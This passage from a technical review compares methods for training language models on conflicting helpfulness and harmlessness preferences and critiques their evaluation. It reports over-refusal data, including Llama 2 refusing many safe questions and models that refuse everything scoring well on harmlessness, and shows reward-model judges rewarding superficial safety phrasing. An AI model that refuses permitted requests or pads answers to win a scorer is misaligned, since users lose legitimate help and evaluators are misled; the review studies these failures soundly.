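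In the main experiment, Vári-Kakas and colleagues formed all six pairs from the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and kept a pair for an attribute only if the two responses had different scores on it. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the best-scoring response in the dataset. The table shows the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

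| Attribute | Gemma, before | Gemma, equal weights | Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen, before | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 | −57.4 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | −45.2 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 | −61.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 | −54.9 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

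MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on every attribute for both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. When GPT-4o separately judged overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled improved the net win rate by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. It was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain for Gemma, but that test compared it with the untrained model, not with equal weights.

UltraFeedback's attributes mostly agree, so it is a weak test of a method designed to handle conflicting attributes. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains on attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They needed a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.5 for stable training, and they note that it may have dampened conflicts by pulling every attribute's gradient toward the reference model.

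### What can a user still change after training?

Of the methods tested here, only merging lets a user pick a new trade-off without retraining.

| Method | When the user sets the weights | Extra cost compared with one DPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Before training, through the labels | A probability for each pair |
| Weighted sum of losses | Before training | One run for each weighting |
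| Merged models | After training | One run for each attribute |
| λ-DPO | Before training | Scores for several responses on every attribute |
| RACO | Before training | A gradient for each attribute at every step, and a search for $c$ |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Never | A gradient for each attribute at every step |

Researchers disagree about how much computation the gradient methods require. Chen and colleagues call MGDA computationally burdensome for large models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that the extra computation was negligible with four attributes, but their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of attributes, so it would matter more for a dataset with dozens of them.

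MGDA-Decoupled calculates the weight of each attribute itself and does not accept user weights. That may suit someone who wants every attribute to improve and has no view on their relative importance, but it is a poor fit for a developer who considers safety more important than detail.

### Can a pair with no good response teach anything?

Neither A nor B is a good answer to the cleaning question. The per-pair losses in this section contain only the probabilities of A and B, so none of them directly rewards an answer like C.

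In the Reddit experiment, Chen and colleagues scored each held-out pair by $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(\text{chosen}) - \log\pi_\theta(\text{rejected}))$, once with the quality label and once with the brevity label. On a conflicting pair, the chosen response for one label is the rejected response for the other, so the two scores add up to 1 and no method can raise both averages on those pairs. About 60% of the dataset's pairs conflict. When RACO improved both scores, the joint gain must therefore have come from the remaining pairs, whose labels agree.

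Newly written answers are less constrained, because a model can combine what it learned from different responses. In one of the examples from Chen and colleagues, a user plans to break an annoying acquaintance's bike brakes. The Gemma base model trained with AMoPO called this a great plan, while the one trained with RACO told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person or reporting the behaviour. The second answer is better on both attributes, but it is a single selected example, and the model could have learned that behaviour from consistent pairs. The experiment with a separate output head for each attribute trained only on conflicting pairs, so it is better evidence that such pairs can improve both attributes. Its gains still depended on how the model generalised, since the training data contained no answer that was better on both.

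## Can new responses be generated that win on every attribute?

A more direct fix is to write a new response that beats the existing ones on every attribute. For the cleaning question, that is response C, which is more helpful and more harmless than both A and B. The trainer can then replace the A–B comparison with C over A and C over B. Neither new pair has a conflict, and the data now includes an example of what the model should write.

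Training on the new pairs makes both A and B less likely, so it doesn't determine which of the two is more likely than the other. If the trained model can't produce anything like C for some question, it will probably favour whichever of A and B was more likely under the reference model.

Paying people to write thousands of such responses would be expensive, so researchers have mostly had the model being trained write them. The hard part is checking that a new response wins on every attribute.

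### How SIPO writes and checks a response

Li and colleagues call their method SIPO. It takes the conflicting pairs from a dataset and works in five steps:

1. Train one DPO model per attribute on the original labels, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
2. Write drafts with both models at once, by mixed decoding. For each next word, the method takes a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. If the helpfulness model gives a word 80% and the harmlessness model gives it 20%, with one alternative word, equal weights give 50% and a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness gives about 70%. Different weights produce bolder or more cautious drafts.
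3. Ask a model for three short suggestions that would make the draft safer and more helpful, then have the models that wrote the draft revise it. On BeaverTails the harmlessness model wrote the suggestions.
4. Score the drafts and rewrites with six models, namely the two attribute models and four merged versions of them. Keep a response only if all six score it above both originals. If several pass, take the one with the highest average.
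5. Train each attribute model again with DPO on the new pairs, C over A and C over B. An extra loss term raises the probability of C directly, to limit forgetting.

The four merged models may add little to the filter. If each merged model's score is roughly the weighted average of the two attribute models' scores, any response that wins under both attribute models also wins under all four merged models.

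The printed formula for the scores also leaves out the reference model's probability, so taken literally it would strongly favour short responses. The omission is probably a mistake in the paper, since the responses that passed the filter on HelpSteer were more verbose than the originals.

Li and colleagues found a winning response for 2,102 (84%) of 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails and 369 (63%) of 582 from HelpSteer. Many candidates would pass by luck, however. Suppose the candidates and the originals are equally good and their scores on the two attributes are unrelated. One candidate then beats both originals on both attributes one time in nine. With twelve candidates, the number that six weights and one rewrite per draft would give, at least one passes about 54% of the time. The same would be true if the scores were pure noise.

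### How well does SIPO work?

Li and colleagues tested SIPO mainly on LLaMA-2-7B, using 500 held-out questions for BeaverTails and 188 for HelpSteer, and scored the answers with published reward models. SIPO's Pareto front lay above those of the weighted loss, DPO soups, the margin method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, and mixed decoding with the original attribute models. On BeaverTails, the average gains were 2.1 points in helpfulness reward and 3.0 in harmlessness reward.

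Mixed decoding is the most informative of these baselines because SIPO also uses it to combine the final models. Mixed decoding alone beat all the DPO-based methods, so part of SIPO's lead over them comes from decoding rather than the new pairs. SIPO's lead over mixed decoding was larger on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer. The new pairs also improved DPO soups, which merge the attribute models into one, on both datasets. This is useful in practice because a merged model runs once for each word, while mixed decoding runs every attribute model.

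Removing the filter and training on a random selection of rewrites hurt results the most. On HelpSteer, performance fell below plain mixed decoding at some weights. Removing the rewriting step also lowered the front on both datasets, but by less. So the filter's scores are informative, even if some rewrites pass by luck.

The choice of pairs mattered too:

| Pairs for each attribute's model | BeaverTails | HelpSteer |
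|---|---|---|
| C over both originals | Best | Best |
| C over the preferred original only | About as good | Lower |
| C over the preferred original, and that one over the other | Lower | Lower |
| Only the original label | Worst | Worst, below mixed decoding |

The third row contains C and still does worse than the first, apparently because it also includes the conflicting label.

As a control, Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on pairs whose labels already agreed. This didn't help, and sometimes did worse than mixed decoding without further training. If SIPO worked by improving the writing in general, it should have helped there too. The gain therefore seems to come from the conflicting pairs, although a consistent pair already has a clear winner and may leave less to improve.

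The weakest result concerns the new responses themselves. Li and colleagues compared them with the originals using the outside reward models, which took no part in the filtering:

| Dataset | Attribute | New responses against the better originals |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness | +96.83% |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness | −11.75% |
| HelpSteer | Correctness | +6.03% |
| HelpSteer | Verbosity | +27.44% |

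The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward scale has no natural zero. Helpfulness fell by about 0.4 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that annotators would pick the more helpful original about 60% of the time. Each new response scored higher on helpfulness than both originals with SIPO's own scorers, but with an independent scorer the new responses scored lower on average than the more helpful original. Many of the "non-conflicting" BeaverTails pairs probably still contain a conflict.

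The final models still became more helpful, which is possible because a training response can improve a model without beating the best original response, as long as it is better than what the model would otherwise write.

### Reward Consistency Sampling

Xu and colleagues' filter experiment kept the model safe but lost most of the helpfulness gain, so they added responses to make up for the pairs the filter removes. For every prompt in the helpfulness data, they sample eight responses from the harmlessness-trained model and add the original two. They score all ten on both attributes and keep the pairs in which one response is strictly better on both, so a new response does not have to beat the originals. Of these pairs, they train on the one with the largest helpfulness gap.

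With responses A to D, this rule picks C over D. Without C, it picks A over D, because A is three points more helpful and also safer. The chosen response would then be A, which has the late warning about bleach. The method needs one consistent pair, and no response has to beat both originals.

That makes the requirement very easy to meet. With eight samples per prompt, every prompt had a consistent pair for two attributes, and only 30 prompts lacked one for three attributes. Even if two attributes were unrelated, only about one prompt in 3.6 million would have no consistent pair among ten responses.

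The table shows results for DPO on helpfulness data after harmlessness training, which had raised the harmless rate to 90.38.

| Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 | 71.24 | 60.24 |
| Mixed with the harmlessness pairs | 76.53 | 63.72 | 83.26 | 52.09 |
| New samples, best against worst by average reward | 74.57 | 66.88 | 80.76 | 55.40 |
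| New samples, consistent pairs | 84.42 | 71.13 | 84.15 | 62.85 |

On UltraFeedback, the new pairs kept nearly all the helpfulness of the original data and lost 6 points of harmlessness instead of 34. The method in the third row also uses new samples but picks pairs by a weighted sum, so the gap between the last two rows is decent evidence that the consistency rule helps.

However, the comparison to the original pairs used different learning rates. The appendix gives 0.0001 for the original data, a fifth of that for the new UltraFeedback pairs, and a tenth for HelpSteer2. A lower learning rate usually keeps a model closer to where it started, and this model started out safe, so some of the preserved harmlessness may come from the lower rate. Training on the original pairs at the lower rate would test this.

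The advantage also varies with the training method. With the margin method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, the new UltraFeedback pairs scored 65.00 for harmlessness and 81.42 for helpfulness. Mixed data scored higher on harmlessness (69.42) but lower on helpfulness (75.03).

Xu and colleagues tested each part of the selection rule on HelpSteer2:

| Selection rule | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
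|---|---|---|
| Consistent, largest helpfulness gap | 84.15 | 62.85 |
| Consistent, random choice | 86.73 | 55.04 |
| Largest helpfulness gap, consistent or not | 70.00 | 69.56 |

Only the full rule beats the original pairs on both measures. But the three rows still show a trade-off, since requiring consistency raises harmlessness by 14 points and lowers helpfulness by almost 7 points.

Their three-attribute test adds a stage of training for truthfulness, measured on TruthfulQA. Using UltraFeedback with the original pairs at every stage, the final model scored 52.69 for harmlessness, 70.93 for helpfulness and 67.03 for truthfulness. With consistent pairs at both the helpfulness and truthfulness stages, it scored 86.34, 75.52 and 67.04. The whole gain was in the first two attributes. (UltraFeedback's overlap with TruthfulQA makes these truthfulness scores unreliable, but the HelpSteer2 scores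 were nearly equal as well.)

When only the truthfulness stage used consistent pairs, harmlessness ended at 62.11, so the method seems much better at preserving safety than at restoring it. When Xu and colleagues ran another version of that stage without requiring the chosen response to win on helpfulness, harmlessness rose to 72.30 and helpfulness fell from 76.14 to 72.90. Choosing which attributes must agree therefore acts like weighting the attributes.

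### Do more samples produce better answers?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 64 samples would contain a response like C more often than eight would, using prompts from SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, and found little improvement. They chose the highest-scoring safe response and rejected the lowest-scoring unsafe one, or the lowest-scoring safe one if every response was safe. "Two-stage" below means training for safety before helpfulness, and "together" means training on both at once.

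| Samples per prompt | Two-stage: harmless | Two-stage: helpful | Together: harmless | Together: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.81 | 39.56 | 99.52 | 54.41 |
| 32 | 97.88 | 34.40 | 99.61 | 53.04 |
| 64 | 97.50 | 46.39 | 99.42 | 54.33 |

Huang and colleagues present these results as a failure of sampling, which is a bit harsh. Training on both together roughly doubled the harmless rate and still improved helpfulness slightly compared with the model before preference training (46.73 and 50.00). But quadrupling the samples brought no further gain, and more than 30% of responses to the safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness score of 1, however many the model wrote.

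Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits how well a response can do on both attributes, and their method, MORA, changes the prompts. It finds prompts whose responses score poorly on one attribute, such as helpfulness, and has a language model combine each with a query that draws out that attribute. The model being trained then answers several versions of the combined prompt. MORA keeps the version with the widest gap between the best response that meets the other attributes' requirements and the worst one that doesn't, and trains on that pair. They report an average gain of 4.6% across attributes when training on them together, and gains of 5% to 12.4% on single attributes in sequential training, with harmless rates above 97%.

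The evidence doesn't show that prompts are the cause, because all the samples came from one model. If that model refuses a request 99% of the time, nearly all of 64 samples will be refusals, but a stronger model might still find a safe and useful answer. Li and colleagues suggest having such a model write the responses but didn't try it. MORA fuses the serial killer question with a request for help with a crime novel, which produces a prompt with a good answer. Users can still ask the original question, though, and MORA leaves it unanswered.

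OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in August 2025, has the same aim but uses reinforcement learning. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the model first learns by imitation to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as redirecting the user to something safe. The reward model scores each answer by itself, so the method doesn't need a pair of responses or a new response that beats both. Among production models, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the earlier o3 on dual-use prompts (questions with both legitimate and harmful uses), and its remaining failures were less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but the paper's controlled experiments found differences in the same direction.

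### Are the judges right, and do they favour length?

SIPO and Reward Consistency Sampling use the same kind of model to write responses and to judge them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates also tends to favor responses with mistakenly high scores, which may explain why SIPO's new responses did worse on helpfulness under outside scoring.

The reward models used as judges also often score material unlike their training data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that current reward-modelling methods fail when the prompts used for reinforcement learning or for picking the best of several samples differ from the reward model's training prompts. Xu and colleagues' method is exposed to this problem because its harmlessness scorer was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and then scored answers to UltraFeedback questions. Reassuringly, the method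 also worked with ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model, which gave better helpfulness results than the DPO-based scores.

A rewrite can change very little, as in an example from Li and colleagues. A user asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children, and the original answer suggests support for families and financial incentives to delay childbearing. The critique advises against restrictions on reproductive choices. The rewrite opens by saying people should make their own reproductive choices without interference, then repeats the original answer almost word for word, including the phrase about preventing people on welfare from having kids. A scorer could easily count the new first sentence as a gain in safety, although the proposals are the same.

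Length is a more systematic concern. On HelpSteer, SIPO explicitly prompts for a response that is "more correct and verbose", so longer answers are intended. In one example, an answer about cooking with dill grows from one paragraph to three, and the new response wins on both attributes only if longer counts as better.

Scores from DPO models have their own length problem because they are sums over the words in a response. Suppose harmlessness training has raised the log-probability of each word in a certain style by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-word answer in that style scores 0.2 and a 300-word answer scores 0.6, although neither is better word for word. The effect reverses for styles that training made less likely. Neither method corrects for this. Xu and colleagues also measure helpfulness by a GPT-4o win rate with no stated adjustment for length, and earlier UltraFeedback experiments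 suggest that such judges favor long answers.

A quick check would be to count how often the chosen response is the longer one in the new pairs and in the original pairs. In a stronger check, human annotators would compare a few hundred new responses with both original responses, one attribute at a time, without knowing which response is new.

### Which prompts have no winning response?

No response can strictly beat an original that already has the top score on an attribute. In the earlier murder example, the instructions scored 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while the refusal scored 1 and 4. No response can score above 5, and a safe one couldn't even tie on helpfulness if helpfulness means doing what the user asked. A reward model with an open-ended scale has no maximum score, but this conflict between safety and helpfulness remains.

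Some evidence suggests that prompts for which no response can win on every attribute are common in safety data. *GD²PO* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, found that the share of responses with conflicting rewards stayed high throughout training on helpfulness and safety, whereas on some other tasks it fell quickly after an early peak. Real trade-offs could explain this pattern, but so could a model that never learns to write answers that are both helpful and safe. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some of these conflicts aren't trade-offs, because safety or legal requirements can rule out a helpful answer. It recommends measuring whether a model keeps to such limits under pressure, rather than its average helpfulness.

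The number of prompts with a winning response also depends on what counts as helpful. No safe response can win under the bomb example in the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, but one can under the panther example, which prefers conservation advice. OpenAI's reward for indirect help is closer to the panther example. Some of the apparent progress in removing the trade-off may therefore come from a broader definition of helpfulness. Such a definition can be reasonable, but a trainer should state it.

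Even when no response can beat both originals, a better refusal is usually possible. Suppose response E declines the murder request, explains why and gives a crisis line number, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. It scores higher than the plain refusal on both attributes but lower than the instructions on helpfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for this kind of answer by keeping the refusal and steering the rest of the response toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

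SIPO would discard E because it doesn't beat both originals. Reward Consistency Sampling would keep E and train the model to prefer it to the plain refusal, since those two form the only consistent pair among the three responses. Neither method would train the model to prefer E to the instructions, so a trainer who wants that preference has to add the pair under a safety-first rule.

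## How well do the experiments measure the trade-off a model has learned?

Most of the fronts and win rates in the preceding sections come from automatic judges, and many of the studies use the same few. A flaw in one judge can make a method look better in several papers at once.

### Reward models as judges

To draw a Pareto front, researchers have a model answer a few hundred test questions and score each answer with one reward model per attribute. Li and colleagues treat these scores as "ground-truth". They used the reward and cost models that the Peking University group released with its data for BeaverTails, and a reward model with outputs named after HelpSteer's correctness and verbosity ratings for HelpSteer. Chen and colleagues used later versions of the Peking University models.

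The judge and the trained model have therefore learned from the same kind of labels, including any biases in them. Suppose the annotators tended to rate answers as safer when they ended with "consult a professional", and the harmlessness judge learned to give that line an extra 0.5 points. DPO on those labels teaches a model to add the line to every answer. The measured front then moves outward by up to 0.5 points, though the answers are no safer. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 0.5-point advantage means winning 62% of comparisons.

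The reported gains are also suspiciously large when converted to preference rates. SIPO's average improvements of 2.1 points on helpfulness and 3.0 on harmlessness would mean that annotators prefer its answers about 89% and 95% of the time, respectively. A few hundred human comparisons could test that.

Some judges are also much weaker than the models they grade. In a further test on Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off between quality and faithfulness to the original post. RACO had the best fronts. However, the summaries came from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the quality judge was built on GPT-2 and the faithfulness judge on BART, both from 2019.

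The problem also arises in online training. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, train a model on responses it writes during training. Reward models label those responses, and open reward models score the final answers. If these are the same reward models, as seems likely, the test mostly shows how well training raised the scores they give.

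### A refusal rate can't tell safe from useless

The usual alternative for harmlessness is AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Xu and colleagues' harmless rates are the share of answers to these instructions that a safety classifier classified as harmless. A model that refuses every request would score 100%, but Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless" in *XSTest*.

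Measuring helpfulness separately only partly solves this. Xu and colleagues measured it on AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions represent what people typed into a public chatbot demo. A model that refuses everything would lose nearly every comparison there. But a model that refuses only requests that sound dangerous, including harmless ones such as how to kill weeds, could do well on both tests, because few ordinary instructions sound dangerous.

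### AlpacaEval and its length correction

In the standard version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answer against a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily answer length changes the win rate. The baseline, also a GPT-4 Turbo model, scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

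Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's overall strength against the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function flattens, so the thousandth extra word has less effect than the hundredth. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

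Suppose the strength and difficulty terms cancel, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%, and the corrected win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues also keep $\phi$ small with a mild penalty. Otherwise a developer could cut off the answers to questions the model gets wrong, and the regression would attribute the losses to length.

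After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%, so most but not all of the length effect was gone. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the length instructions still moved the corrected win rate of one 8-billion-parameter model between 23% and 29%. That six-point range is twice the lead that preference divergence had over its single-scorer variant on the same measure.

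The main evidence that the correction helps is that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But those models differ greatly in quality, and a measure that ranks them well can still be unreliable for comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in how the trainer handled conflicting pairs.

Xu and colleagues measured win rates against their own starting model, so the results can't be compared with the published leaderboard, and correcting them for length would require a new regression.

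Experiments should not correct for length when verbosity or brevity is one of the attributes. If a model gives up detail to be brief, the correction hides part of the trade-off being studied. In that case, experiments should report average length as a separate result.

### What a single average hides

Several papers summarise a trade-off with one number. Xu and colleagues average the harmless rate and the win rate. This counts one more safe answer per hundred harmful requests the same as one more win per hundred comparisons with the starting model, though there is no particular reason to value them equally.

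The starting model averages 48.37. A model that refuses everything would score about 100 and 0, an average of 50, so it would count as an improvement.

The equal weights don't match the training weights either. For two of the three training methods, Xu and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.9 in training but 0.5 in evaluation.

A better summary is the range of weights for which a method wins. Xu and colleagues tested their generated pairs in six settings, which combined three training methods with two helpfulness datasets:

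| Training method and helpfulness data | When do the generated pairs beat every other way of preparing the data? |
|---|---|
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | Any weights |
| SPO, UltraFeedback | Any weights |
| SPO, HelpSteer2 | Any weights |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | Harmlessness weight above 4% |
| MODPO, UltraFeedback | Harmlessness weight below 59% |
| MODPO, HelpSteer2 | Harmlessness weight below 82% |

MODPO is the margin method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, and SPO is a related method that trains on one attribute after another. In the first three settings, the generated pairs gave the best score on both measures, so they come out ahead without any averaging. This is stronger evidence than the averages, though the other problems with the two measures still apply.

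Xie and colleagues summarise each front with its hypervolume, the area that the models on the front dominate, measured from a fixed corner. Suppose one model scores 90 for harmlessness and 40 for helpfulness, and another scores 60 and 70. Measured from (0, 0), together they cover 90 × 40 + 60 × 30 = 5,400 of a possible 10,000. Adding a model that scores 80 and 65 raises this to 5,900. A model that refuses everything covers no area, because its helpfulness is zero.

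Hypervolume needs no attribute weights, but it depends on the reference point and the scales of the attributes, so it is only useful for comparing methods within a single experiment.

Another of their measures needs more care. Conditional reward dispersion is meant to show how consistently a model behaves at one setting of the weights, with lower values being better. It is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the rewards, which for two attributes is

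$$\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards and $\rho$ is their correlation. If helpfulness and harmlessness trade off sharply from answer to answer, with a correlation of −0.9, the score is 81% lower than for uncorrelated rewards with the same spread. A model that swings between reckless and useless answers could look consistent.

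### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest measures whether a model refuses safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, which AdvBench and AlpacaEval both miss. It has ten groups of 25 safe questions, and the resemblance is different in each group. Some questions use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about the private details of fictional characters. XSTest also includes unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, so a model can't pass by answering everything.

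Röttger and colleagues labelled every answer by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, even if it is wrong, so XSTest detects refusals but doesn't measure helpfulness. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its default system prompt (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), the rates fell to 14% and 15.6%. Two studies that use different system prompts could therefore get very different refusal rates from the same model.

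According to *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), XSTest had become too easy for the best models. It is still somewhat useful for testing small models after preference training, as SafeDPO's refusals showed.

OR-Bench has 80,000 supposedly safe prompts. Mixtral, a language model, wrote toxic requests and rewrote each one into five milder versions, and three other models decided by majority vote which of these were safe. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to test whether a model still refuses real threats. A keyword search identifies refusals on the full set, and GPT-4 identifies them on the smaller sets.

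Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Ranking models by harmlessness alone is therefore close to ranking them by caution. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from early 2024 refused only 12.7% of the hard safe prompts, down from 57.4% for the March 2023 version, but it also refused only 62% of the toxic ones. Among Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 refused 96.0% of the hard safe prompts, Llama 3 refused 37.7% and Llama 3.1 refused 3.0%. The tests include no models released after 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

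The hard subset may also contain prompts that a model should refuse. The voting models pass about 16% of toxic prompts as safe, and Cui, Chiang and colleagues calculate that at most about 1.8% of the accepted prompts, or 1,440 of the 80,000, are toxic. The share would be higher in the hard subset, which keeps only prompts that several models refused. For example, if 1.8% of the accepted prompts are toxic, and models refuse 90% of the toxic prompts and 5% of the safe ones, about a quarter of the refused prompts are toxic. Unless a later check removed these, a model that refuses nothing in the hard subset would be too permissive.

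### How much evidence is there?

Most experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some use models as small as 0.5 billion. Nearly all cover two or three attributes. Those with four or more mostly use UltraFeedback or HelpSteer, where the attributes largely agree. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both list larger models and more attributes as work they haven't done. Since Bai and colleagues found that training on helpfulness and harmlessness together worked better in larger models, results from small models may overstate the conflict.

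The tests are small too. Xu and colleagues' harmless rates are consistent with a test of 520 prompts, which would give a margin of error of about 3 points at a rate of 85%. On XSTest, the margin for SafeDPO's refusal rate is about 4 points. These margins account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. The main results tables from Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give one number per setting and don't show how much results vary across training runs.

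A bigger gap is that none of these studies compares filtering, safety-first rules, weighting and generated responses on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues compared RACO only with two other weighting methods. Kim and colleagues compared a safety-first rule with a filter and with an adjustable penalty, but not with generated responses. Li and colleagues compared generated responses with several ways of weighting or merging, but not with a safety-first rule. The studies also use different starting models, data and judges, so their results aren't directly comparable.

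### An experiment on the same pairs

PKU-SafeRLHF is the best available source of pairs, because many of its pairs have all the labels the methods need. A reasonable training pool would have 20,000 of these pairs, half of them conflicting, plus 10,000 ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback. Every version of the experiment would include the ordinary pairs unchanged. The test set should use prompts that don't appear in the training pool, since the same prompt can appear in many pairs.

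Each version would change only the treatment of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs:

| Version | Treatment of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Use the helpfulness label |
| Harmlessness only | Use the harmlessness label |
| Filter | Delete the conflicting pairs |
| Random deletion | Delete as many pairs at random, and keep both labels at equal weight on the rest |
| Safety-first | Choose the safe response, and drop pairs with two unsafe responses |
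| Safety-first, all pairs | The same, but choose the less harmful of two unsafe responses |
| Weighted loss (three runs) | Keep both labels, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on helpfulness |
| Generated, consistent | Replace conflicting pairs with new ones in which one response wins on both attributes |
| Generated, unfiltered | Replace them with new pairs chosen by average score |

Random deletion shows whether a filter helps because it removes conflicts or only because it changes the amount of data. The two safety-first versions test whether pairs of unsafe responses explain why DPO-safe-first did so much worse than SafeDPO. Merging the two single-attribute models would add a DPO soup without extra training.

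All versions should use ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$, system prompt and number of training steps. Each should also get the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate.

For every model, the researchers would report:

- the share of harmful answers to held-out harmful prompts, by severity
- refusals on XSTest and on a sample of OR-Bench that people have checked
- the length-corrected win rate on ordinary instructions
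- the average length of the answers

No automatic judge should have been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF or UltraFeedback. To check the judges, people should rate a few hundred answers per version, one attribute at a time, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The three weighted runs and the two single-attribute runs trace a front. Filtering, the safety-first rules and generation each give a single point. If that point lies outside the front, the method offers something that changing the weights can't, but if it lies on the front, the method is equivalent to choosing a weight. Refusal rates should be compared only between models with the same share of harmful answers.

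Running each version with five random seeds would show how much results vary between runs. Each seed should change the sample of training pairs, the order of the data and the generated responses. All versions should use the same five samples, so that researchers can compare the versions seed by seed.

The table describes eleven versions of the training run. Running each version with five seeds on two starting models, one cautious and one not, would take 110 runs. Trying three learning rates once for each version and model would add 66. Zhang and colleagues needed 33.6 GPU hours for one DPO run on all their UltraFeedback pairs. At that rate, all 176 runs would take about 5,900 GPU hours, not including generating responses or paying annotators.
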